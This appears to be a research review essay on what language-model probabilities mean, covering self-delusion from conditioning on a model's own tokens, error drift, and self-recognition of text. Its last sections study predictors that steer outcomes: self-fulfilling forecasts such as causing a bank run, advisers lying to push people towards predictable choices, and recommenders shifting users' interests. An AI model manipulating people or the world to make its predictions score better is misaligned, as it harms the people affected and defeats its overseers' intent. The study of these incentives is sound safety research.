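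Few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but the loss barely constrains a model's predictions on very improbable ones. A model's excess loss is a sum over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If a kind of prompt makes up one in a billion contexts and a model's predictions there are 10 nats worse than they should be, its average loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about learning a task from examples in the prompt. However small a difference in loss we allow, some model within that distance of the true distribution fails to learn from the examples if the prompt is long enough.

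The 2035 page is one of these cases. Hubinger and colleagues note that "what is in the training set" is not well defined at deployment, because there is no training set then, so one has to add "as if this were training". They describe two ways a model could extend its mapping from the world to text beyond the training data. It could learn a fixed physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites between certain years, or it could consider every stream of data that might produce text like this, including simulated ones. Both fit the training text. They would prefer the physical version for safety reasons, and they expect that only research into a network's internals will show which mapping a given model uses.

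In some cases, facts about the world could make one continuation correct. Whether a drug would have lowered blood pressure in a trial depends on chemistry and on the patients, and most people would accept that the question has an answer even if nobody runs the trial. The wording of the trial report is much less settled, and nothing in the world determines the next line of a sonnet.

Hubinger and colleagues use a different standard. They compare prompting to picking a branch from many possible worlds, where the branches lie in the model's own expectations rather than in reality. A continuation is then correct if it follows from everything else the model expects, so a badly informed model can answer correctly and still be wrong about the world. This standard risks being circular, because we learn about a model's expectations mainly from its continuations. We can still test whether the expectations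 agree with each other, as the tense experiment does. After a prompt that changes the date, the stated year and the implied year differ, so at least those models often have no single set of expectations about the date for a continuation to follow from.

Vintage models let us check some hypotheticals against the world. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its log loss on short descriptions of 2,344 historical events, together with their dates. The loss was higher for events after 1913, while a modern model's loss stayed comparatively flat. Because 1935 is in our past, we can compare what the 1913 model writes about that year with real text. The comparison is fair only if nothing from after 1913 has leaked into the training text, which is hard to guarantee. Luo and colleagues report, for example,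 that Talkie correctly identified the US president in 1936.

Even in a clean comparison, researchers have to decide what to compare the model's output with. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's output describes a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. This is a very poor forecast of 2026, but it may be quite a good prediction of what a page about 2026 would have contained if somebody had written it in 1930. Researchers can score the model against either standard, but the scores don't show which standard to use.

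### Text, events and answers

So far, "the probability of a continuation" has meant how often some text would follow. People who use models usually want something else. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers often confuse three different things. Take the prompt "She tossed a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. It landed on". People who write about coins favour heads, so suppose 80% of texts with this opening continue with "heads".

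| What the probability refers to | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| How often the text continues with "heads" | 80% |
| How often the coin lands heads | 60% |
| How often the best guess is "heads" | 100% |

The last row follows from aiming for accuracy. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Always guessing heads is also better than always guessing tails because the coin lands heads more often, whereas in the earlier example of a model scored on its own tokens, always writing B was as good as always writing A.

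The training objective of a base model corresponds to the top row, but the model can still produce the other two numbers, depending on what the prompt implies about the writer. If the prompt makes clear that the writer saw the toss and always reports it truthfully, "heads" follows 60% of the time. If the writer didn't see the toss, knows the odds and is trying to guess right, a rational writer always writes "heads", and a perfect predictor of that text gives it 100%. On the camera account, this is also back inference, with the writer's knowledge and purpose among the hidden circumstances.

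Outside such cases, text is a skewed record of events. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Newspapers also favour the unusual, so even a perfect sample of the real front pages from March 2035 would greatly overrepresent plane crashes relative to safe flights.

Wagner and Abend use the distinction to criticise much published work. For example, researchers have compared a model's probabilities for the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answers when asked which word is most likely to come next, and treated any mismatch as a defect. But if "are" is the most common continuation, the model should always answer "are" when asked and should still sometimes continue the text with another word. Similarly, a model may always give the same birth date for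 somebody only because no other date is more likely to be right, so the high probability of that answer doesn't measure confidence that it is true. Wagner and Abend assume that there is one persistent distribution of language for a model to learn, which they admit is probably an oversimplification.

For the probability of an event, they favour asking the model to write the number out, since this is the only common method whose aim matches what the user wants, though it still depends on the model being good at the task. Samples may not match a probability even when the prompt states it correctly. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told Llama-3.1 the bias of a coin and asked it to produce tosses. All four wordings of the request gave noticeably skewed results, although those that stated the probability of both outcomes did better.

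A further problem arises when the model itself supplies the outcome. Suppose it samples "heads" and the program adds the word to the prompt. The word then counts as an observation in the formula for back inference, and so as evidence about what the writer saw, even though it came from a random draw.

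## The view that each generated token is an action

A model that samples "heads" and then treats the word as evidence about the coin makes an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. They hold that a model should condition only on tokens from outside. A token it produced is an action and should count as an intervention, written do(x), which gives no evidence about what usually causes such a token.

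A model doesn't learn in training to distinguish its own tokens from those it observes, because every token in the training text came from somebody else. During training, conditioning on all of them as evidence is correct and gives the lowest expected log loss. A model that predicted its training data perfectly could therefore still mistakenly treat its own tokens as evidence when it starts generating text.

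### Two boxes

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box, and a model learns from records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that gets opened, and $o$ what is inside, with $+1$ for the prize. Before the expert moves, the model can do no better than give each box a probability of 1/2. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there:

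$$P(o=+1 \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1.$$

This is right, since the expert never opens the box with the frog.

Now the model plays. It draws a box at random, say box 1, and the choice becomes part of its input. If it uses the same formula, it expects the prize with probability 1, and it would have expected the prize just as firmly after drawing box 2. In fact, a random choice finds the prize half the time, and the correct calculation is

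$$P(o=+1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The only difference is that $P(\theta)$ has replaced $P(\theta \mid a)$. The prize's location is a hidden common cause, because it determines which box the expert opens and helps determine what is inside that box. The expert's choice therefore reveals the location. A random draw is independent of the location, so it leaves the probabilities for the location unchanged. The draw still affects what the model finds, because it determines which box the model opens.

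If the opened box holds the frog, the conditioning formula gives no answer, because frogs never appear in the records and the model has to divide zero by zero, as with the forbidden prompts of the artificial language. The formula with the intervention implies that the prize is in the other box.

The right formula depends on what causes what, which we can't determine from the records alone. Ortega and colleagues point out that if choosing a box caused the prize to be there, conditioning on the choice would be correct. Fiction is similar because the text determines where the prize is, so a model that writes "she opened the first box" and then lets her find the prize has made no mistake. By the chain rule, conditioning on every earlier token makes rollouts resemble the training texts. The error arises only when something outside the text, such as a real box or a real user's bank balance, determines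 part of what comes next. This limits the disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues, since sampling hypothetical text and acting on real boxes are different tasks.

### Learning from outcomes but not from choices

The proposed remedy is to keep updating on observations but not on one's own actions. After an action and its outcome, ordinary conditioning multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by two factors: how likely the expert would have been to take that action, and how likely the outcome was. The remedy drops the first factor:

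$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The action still appears in the last term, because one can't interpret an outcome without knowing what was tried.

Acting on these beliefs amounts to Thompson sampling, a method for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The model uses its current probabilities to draw one hypothesis about the hidden facts, then does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It updates its probabilities on the outcome and draws again.

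Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model, not knowing which is best, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Under the remedy, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to 7.7%. Under conditioning, it rises to 33%, because the model counts its own random choice as an expert's recommendation, and the recommendation outweighs the loss. Under conditioning, each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best.

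They ran three games of twenty rounds under each rule. With conditioning, the model played a wrong machine nineteen times in the first game, winning five times. It found the best machine in the second game, but played another wrong machine fourteen times in the third. With the remedy, it had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of each game. Three games are too few to estimate how often each rule fails, but the arithmetic shows why conditioning gets stuck on a wrong machine.

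To train a model to follow the remedy, Ortega and colleagues use two kinds of error signal. For observations, they use the usual log loss on what appeared, which they call factual teaching. For actions, they use what they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action, which goes into the history. Next, the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the log loss uses that action. The training program then discards the expert's action, so the model cannot infer anything from it.

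This works because the model samples its actions using only the history it has seen, so they carry no further information about the hidden facts. A model that treated them as evidence about those facts would have a higher loss. Ortega and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model's predictions treat its past actions as interventions.

Counterfactual teaching also supplies the target that is missing when a model generates text, because the expert's choice is a known correct answer at any position the model reaches. Scheduled sampling had no such answer, since it changed the input but kept the old target. But counterfactual teaching requires the expert to be available during training. A recorded demonstration can't show what the expert would have done after a different earlier action, and switching to another record that begins with that action doesn't help, because the hidden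 facts may differ. Web text consists of records, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from records alone as an open problem.

Some practical methods look similar but are used for other reasons. In DAgger, an older procedure for training robots and other agents, an expert also says what to do in the situations a learner gets into. This is meant to cover situations missing from the demonstrations. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner predicts the expert better, whereas the bias from hidden facts remains however much data there is. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) explains why this often beats training on fixed examples by assuming that the teacher is noisy. So the success of such methods isn't in itself evidence that self-delusion was the problem.

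### When the context reveals the hidden facts

If the input already gives the prize's location, the choice of box adds no information, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Partial information makes the error smaller. Suppose that, given a note, the model assigns 99% probability to the prize being in box 1 and 1% to box 2, and it draws a box with those probabilities. It will find the prize $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 98\%$ of the time, but conditioning on the draw still predicts that it will find the prize every time. The gap is two percentage points, compared with fifty without the note. There is no gap if the expert had no information that the model lacks.

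Ortega and colleagues accept that many practical tasks come close to these cases. How much the problem matters for language models therefore depends on how much writers know that the preceding text doesn't reveal. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* similarly argues that imitation in general goes wrong when the human demonstrator knows more than the model. The post counts prompting GPT-3 to behave like an agent as imitation of this kind.

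*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from question answering. A model that can't identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of its input. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats the guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and builds on it in later text. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave Maxwell a 5% chance before guessing, and that people who write such statements are right 95% of the time. Conditioning on the guess raises the probability to roughly 95%, whereas treating it as an intervention leaves it at 5%.

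Self-delusion could explain why the model defends Maxwell instead of admitting that it was guessing, but it doesn't explain the first guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

Douglas and colleagues built a game to measure the effect. In the game, a padlock with 15 switches opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. In the training data, experts who know the whole code open the padlock in at most 15 moves. A small transformer can learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but it can't know the other five. It can also learn that whenever an expert stops flipping switches, the padlock opens.

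They measured self-delusion as the divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. They then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as such.

| Training | Self-delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

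For scale, being certain that a lock will open when the true chance is one in four gives a divergence of $\ln 4$, which is also 1.3863. The further training cut self-delusion to about an eighth of its earlier level, but the model opened hardly any more locks. This makes sense, since practice could not reveal five random digits. The training instead improved the model's estimate of its own chances. The expert games were still valuable, as the model that learned from random play almost never succeeded.

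Training a model on its own games worked without an expert because the correct outcomes came from the padlock. Douglas and colleagues regard reinforcement learning on a language model's outputs as a similar remedy. They also describe a related problem, in which a model asked for a successful result chooses its moves as if a weaker player would make the later ones. Their experiments used small models and simple games, so they show that self-delusion can happen and can be reduced, but they don't measure how much occurs in a large language model.

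### Models that continue from their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later measured how larger models react to errors in their own earlier output, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. The higher this share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether it added correctly to its previous total, not whether that total was right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

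The dictionary is in the prompt, so nothing about the world is hidden in this task, but the errors are still evidence about the writer. Ortega and colleagues allow $\theta$ to include anything about a writer that the model can't see. A page of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums, so a model that conditions on its own mistakes should continue as a careless writer would. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

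Mere repetition would also explain part of this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong solution to a problem and asked them to check it and write a new one. On the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 19%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87.5% to 82%. The open models they tested further still did worse when the prompt said the solution was wrong, and on an arithmetic puzzle their new solutions still resembled it in structure. A mistaken belief in the old solution can't explain that. The wrong solutions came from other models, so this isn't strictly a result about a model's own output, but GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

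*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) compared errors placed in the model's earlier turns with errors placed in the user's message. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong code in the model's five previous turns lowered accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. On controversial questions, however, 28% of responses switched sides to agree with the model's own supposed earlier answers, compared with 18% when the user held the opposite view. In smaller models, repetition alone increased confidence. Nam and colleagues picked wrong answers to multiple-choice questions at random and presented them as the model's own. After ten repetitions, the entropy of Llama-3.2-3B's answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.15 bits.

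Other results show that a model can condition on its mistakes without repeating them. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, and the reasoning model R1 recovered well wherever the faulty reasoning came from. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It carried the error through to its answer in 27.8% of cases and corrected it in 26.9%. In the remaining cases, it reached the right answer without mentioning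 the error.

### Whether a model can learn which text is its own

One reply to Ortega and colleagues is that a model could learn to recognise its own text and discount it. They suggest something similar, recommending that a token and its intervened version be "entirely different symbols" for training purposes. The human brain may offer a precedent, since it sends its sensory system a copy of its muscle commands, which is thought to be why people can't tickle themselves. Chat models have a partial equivalent in the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, but base models have no such markers.

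The best evidence that models learn to recognise their own text comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026). Five post-trained models were given one another's answers to the same questions, and each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion parameters, but it was absent in a base model and in post-trained models of about two billion parameters. In OLMo-3 32B, which G. and Lindsey followed through post-training, the effect first appeared after training on example conversations, but only when the text was in the model's own turn. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared without the turn marker.

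Llama-3.1-70B could also report when somebody else had written the start of its answer. For example, G. and Lindsey asked it to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is" as its first words. Across five topics, it gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the answer that the opening was inserted. When they replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a question about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to compare the text with what it was going to write, which someone only reading the text wouldn't know.

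The reply holds only if the model both recognises its own text and draws different conclusions from it than it would from someone else's. Lower entropy doesn't show that the model draws different conclusions, because a model that trusted its own guesses too much would also be more certain after reading them.

Tsui (2025) found in *Self-Correction Bench* that models are worse at correcting errors in their own text than in a user's message. He put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn and measured how often the model still got the right answer. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models often could correct the error but didn't. The effect was smaller for mistakes that models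 had made naturally, because they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these even when the mistakes appeared in a user's message.

Tsui blames the training data, since ordinary conversation datasets contain almost no examples of people correcting themselves. Training on 5,306 such examples reduced the gap by 76%. But a model that learns to correct inserted errors may not learn to correct its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models on artificial errors and found no significant improvement even on simple tasks. The models often detected their own errors and then repeated them.

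A real model shouldn't discount everything it has written either, because with limited computation it can't redo all its work at every token. If it works out 37 × 48 step by step and writes 1776, that result is useful evidence, much like a person's notes. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the number, because the answer already follows from the question. The model should rely on the parts of its text that record a calculation and discount the parts that came from a random draw.

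An experiment could directly test whether a model treats its guesses as interventions by using a question whose answer it doesn't know, such as who wrote a particular book. The researcher would record the probability the model gives to Maxwell being the author, let it guess, and ask for the probability again whenever it guessed Maxwell. In a second condition, somebody who had seen the title page would tell the model that Maxwell was the author. If the model treats its guesses as interventions, its reported probability would stay the same in the first condition and rise sharply in the second.

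## The view that a predictor may work to make its predictions true

If a generated token is an action, some of its effects change how accurate the model's predictions turn out to be. A prediction can come to match the world because the model improves the prediction or because the prediction changes the world. Only the first is possible in training on old text. After deployment, the second is possible too, since a model's output may move a share price, persuade a reader or become the opening of a longer text that the same model continues.

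Some researchers worry that a model might use its influence on outcomes to make its predictions come true. They reason that a model may learn something like "be accurate" from training, with no condition about leaving the outcome alone. The safety researcher Abram Demski dramatised the worry in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which people begin to ask whether a machine that only makes predictions will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Nobody has given the machine a goal other than accuracy, and the worry doesn't depend on its having one.

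### What a predictor could gain

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run on its deposits this month, and a model publishes a forecast that the depositors read. If the forecast is 5%, they stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them, but the expected log loss is 0.199 nats for the 5% forecast and 0.056 for the 99% one. A model that chose its forecast to minimize expected log loss would therefore publish the 99% forecast, making a run almost certain.

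Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which people trade on a model's forecast of a share price and a predicted fall sets off a sell-off. They point out that people can't be relied on to refuse to act on the forecast, because even though every shareholder might prefer the price to rise, each is better off selling if they hear it will fall. If people did refuse to act on forecasts that looked bad, a score-seeking model would do best by forecasting outcomes that were predictable and only looked good. Predictable outcomes aren't necessarily ones people want, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

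An adviser can also gain accuracy by lying about questions that will never be answered. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) shows that an adviser who wants to be accurate has an incentive to push the person they advise towards more predictable actions. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects the adviser rates as more likely to succeed. Project A would succeed 60% of the time and project B only 10% of the time. If the adviser is honest, the manager picks A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.673 nats. If the adviser gives A a 5% chance, the manager picks B, and an honest forecast for B has an expected loss of only 0.325 nats. The lie about A doesn't add to the adviser's loss, because nobody tries A and so that forecast never has a target.

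A language model could also make its predictions come true by generating text that is easy to predict. Murphy and Kinniment, who ran some of the first tests of foresight in language models in 2022, imagine a training set with 10,000 uses of the word "this". Ordinary English follows 9,999 of them, and the other is followed by a string of odd symbols and then a long row of a's. To begin that sequence, a model has to output a token with a probability of 0.01%, which adds 9.21 nats of loss, but the a's add almost none. A small model's loss on ordinary prose is about 3.3 nats per token, so three tokens of prose already add more loss than the whole sequence. A model that chose its text to minimize total loss would write the a's, although real text almost never continues that way.

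A myopic model wouldn't write the a's, because it chooses each token only for that token's score. It could still cause the bank run, because that forecast improves its own score. Preventing both requires what *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls consequence-blindness, which means that the model doesn't take the effects of its predictions into account.

### Past data fit several kinds of model

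As janus argued, training on old text gives a model no reward for using its influence on the outcomes it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues add that training doesn't reward ignoring this influence either, because the data contains no cases in which the model's prediction should have affected the outcome but didn't.

In the bank example, one model might ignore its readers and forecast 5%. A second might take its readers into account and also forecast 5%, and a third might take them into account and forecast 99% because that would score better. Only the third is working to make its prediction true. All three can have the same loss on past bank runs, because none of those depositors had read the model's forecasts, so which model we have depends on how it generalises.

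There are reasons to expect a model to take at least some account of how its predictions influence events. The training text includes many discussions of how opinion polls sway voters or how a central bank's forecast moves the markets. A model that predicts next year's news also has to predict a world in which people consult models like it. It could treat its own forecast as a fact about that world without aiming to exploit it, but the world it has to predict would then depend on its prediction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might handle this circularity by starting from a guess and working through a few rounds of reactions. In the bank example, the model would stay at its starting guess whether that was 5% or 99%, so the starting guess matters a great deal.

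The argument for expecting consequence-blindness is that it is the most literal continuation of the training task. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a model's prediction should depend only on how likely the text is to appear in the training data. The post acknowledges that this makes the model miscalibrated when its predictions have effects. For example, a consequence-blind collision alarm would keep giving high probabilities to crashes even when its warnings make drivers brake and avoid them. The post treats this poor calibration as probably an acceptable drawback in a predictor that has no reason to seek power over what it predicts.

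To exploit its influence, a model would also have to detect when it had any. Giving extra probability to the odd symbols after "this" raises the loss on ordinary training text, so training would remove the behavior unless it appeared only when the model was generating. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often detect that they are generating, because their text drifts away from anything in the training data. A reader doubted that a base model would do this without prompting and asked for a reproducible test. The replies contained more anecdotes and a promise of measurements. G. and Lindsey later found signs of such recognition in post-trained models but not in a base model.

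### Closing the loop

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar base their version of the argument on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the mismatch small, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make the input match it. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that a language model already has most of the parts of such a system. In their account, its training text plays the role of the senses, and its outputs are actions that change the text available later.

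They call it "borderline obvious" that a model's outputs affect the world of text, since people post them on websites, carry out plans the model wrote and pick up its ways of explaining things. They are moderately confident that the loop from output back to input will close. In 2023 it was mostly open, because developers trained models only from time to time and on old data. Continuous learning, fine-tuning, internet access and similarity between successive models would all tighten it. They call their account of what happens next speculative. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, a workshop paper from the same year, Kulveit likewise concludes that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop.

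A closed loop may favour computations that pull the world towards the model's predictions, though this step in the argument is speculative. In an example from Kulveit and Hadshar, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and many people learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs. Training the next model on that writing strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation. This can happen with ordinary log loss and doesn't require the model to have goals.

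It is less clear that this loop selects for steering. A model might give two equally good explanations, A and B, half the time each. If people repeat both equally often, the next training set is still half A on average. If people repeat A twice as often as B, A's share rises to 67% in the next training set, then to 80% and 89% in the two after that. The loop favours explanations that people like to repeat, whether or not they make the world more predictable. A computation that merely predicts the popular explanation gets the same reinforcement as one that made it popular. So the model and the world do influence each other, but this could happen without any model choosing outputs for their effects.

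The comparison with the brain also has a weak point, which Kulveit and Hadshar partly acknowledge. Active inference explains wants as predictions that stay fixed. If the brain keeps predicting a comfortable temperature, for instance, the only way to remove the mismatch with what it senses is to get out of the cold. A language model in training can always remove a mismatch by changing its predictions, which is what the training procedure makes it do.

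The same problem arises if the bank's forecaster trains on the outcomes of its own forecasts. The update takes the month's outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. A calm month supports the 5% forecast that preceded it, just as a run supports a 99% forecast. The update doesn't move a model from 5% to 99%, even though the model would score better at 99%. But if somebody deployed many copies of the model at different banks and kept those with the lowest loss, they would keep the ones that forecast runs.

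### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found roughly this contrast between updating a model and selecting among models in their experiments for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a change exists whenever the change would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it had no such incentive, and they wanted to know which training methods would reveal it.

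In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, with squared error as its penalty. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the expected penalty now and removes the other number's whole variance from the expected penalty one step later.

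In this test, ordinary gradient descent stayed with the intended solution. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict. The loss function hadn't changed, but learners that happened to make their own task easier scored better, so they were copied.

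In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 in the current round and loses 1 in the next, so a learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages zero. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to consider only the current reward, which should have made them defect. The plain policy-gradient learners did, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

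A learner could also fail without any selection between copies. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, led to cooperation 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, as if the learner were far-sighted, although it too counted only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues trace this to a correlation between the learner's successive choices. Most of its cooperation came after it had cooperated the time before, and most of its defection came after it had defected. Its estimates therefore partly compared the 0 in the table with the −0.5, as if cooperating now made it more likely that it had cooperated before. This closely resembles the self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' game with two boxes.

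Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Across 20 runs, recommenders with population-based training learned to predict clicks faster and more accurately than those with ordinary training, but they also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less accurate ones caused less change than the ordinary recommenders did. The simulation had some drift built in, so the experiment shows only that the training method can amplify it. Rotating the learners between environments, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

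A base model trained on a fixed collection of text is safer in this respect than any of these learners. Its predictions can't change the text, so training gives it no incentive to influence anything, not even a hidden one. But developers also choose between models. If they keep the version that predicts its users best after a trial period, their choice depends partly on how each version affected its users, much as selection does in population-based training. Choosing once between a handful of versions is far weaker selection than hundreds of rounds of copying, and I know of no reason in these experiments to expect it to produce the same behaviour.

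### Preparing for later text

Language models do some computations early because, as janus explained, training shapes a transformer's earlier computations for later use. People sometimes mistake this for evidence that models steer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research showing that a model retrieves facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, though the next word is almost certainly "is" and doesn't depend on them.

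A comment on the post gives a toy model that separates preparation from steering. A shared component summarises the input. One part of the model uses the summary to predict a first value, and another uses the summary and the true first value to predict a second. Because both parts use the same summary, training may give up some accuracy on the first value to improve accuracy on the second. Suppose the second value is trivial to predict when the first is 0 and very hard when it is 1. The model still gains nothing by predicting 0 more often, because training feeds the true first value into the next step whatever the model predicted. This would no longer hold if training fed in the model's own first value and adjusted the summary according to the results.

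Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much models prepare for later tokens. They distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something of no use for the current token because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where the computations that help now also happen to help later. To tell these apart, they trained some models so that the loss at one position could not adjust the computations at earlier positions. These models can still use the results of those earlier computations, but training never shapes the computations for later use.

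An ordinary transformer did far better than the restricted one on an artificial task in which some outputs were the sum of ten sine functions of earlier inputs. This sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if the model has stored each sine along the way. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary transformer had a normalised loss of 0.003 and the restricted one had a loss of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to store the sines in advance even when the sum was required only 1% of the time.

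On ordinary English, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on short texts.

| Version of GPT-2 | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No training of earlier computations for later use | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions at all | 5.33 |

The restricted model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Another model, which was given the ordinary model's earlier computations and could use all of its own computation for the current token, reached a loss of 3.26 nats. Preparing for later tokens therefore raised the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02 nats.

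Larger models seem to prepare more. In the Pythia family, Wu and colleagues found that the restriction hurt performance more as models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same pattern in informal experiments at Conjecture with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal state reveals about its later outputs. On an artificial grammar, this information declined steadily with distance, but on a path-finding task the state still contained considerable information about distant steps.

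All of this preparation improves predictions of text that the model can't alter, so it would be as useful to a model that only predicted as to one that steered the text.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Models do something closer to planning when they write verse. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet at the line break before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, such as the rhyme, at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

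Other studies find less, or find it only in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state. The classifiers did much better at the line break and the word before it than at positions within the second line, and the signal at the line break emerged only as models got larger. But reading a rhyme from a model's state doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by altering the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. However, the altered models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme when given the original middle of the line. The paper concludes that these models plan forward but not backward.

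*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in smaller open models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters. Changing the state at the line break had no effect on the intended rhyme in 444 pairs of prompts and 8,640 lines of verse. The models may have selected each rhyme only on reaching it, or they may have represented it earlier in a form that the researchers' tools couldn't detect. The result is hard to reconcile with the evidence from one-billion-parameter models in *What's the plan?*, perhaps partly because the methods differed. *Planning or Improvisation?* also notes that Anthropic found features for a planned word in only about half of its poems.

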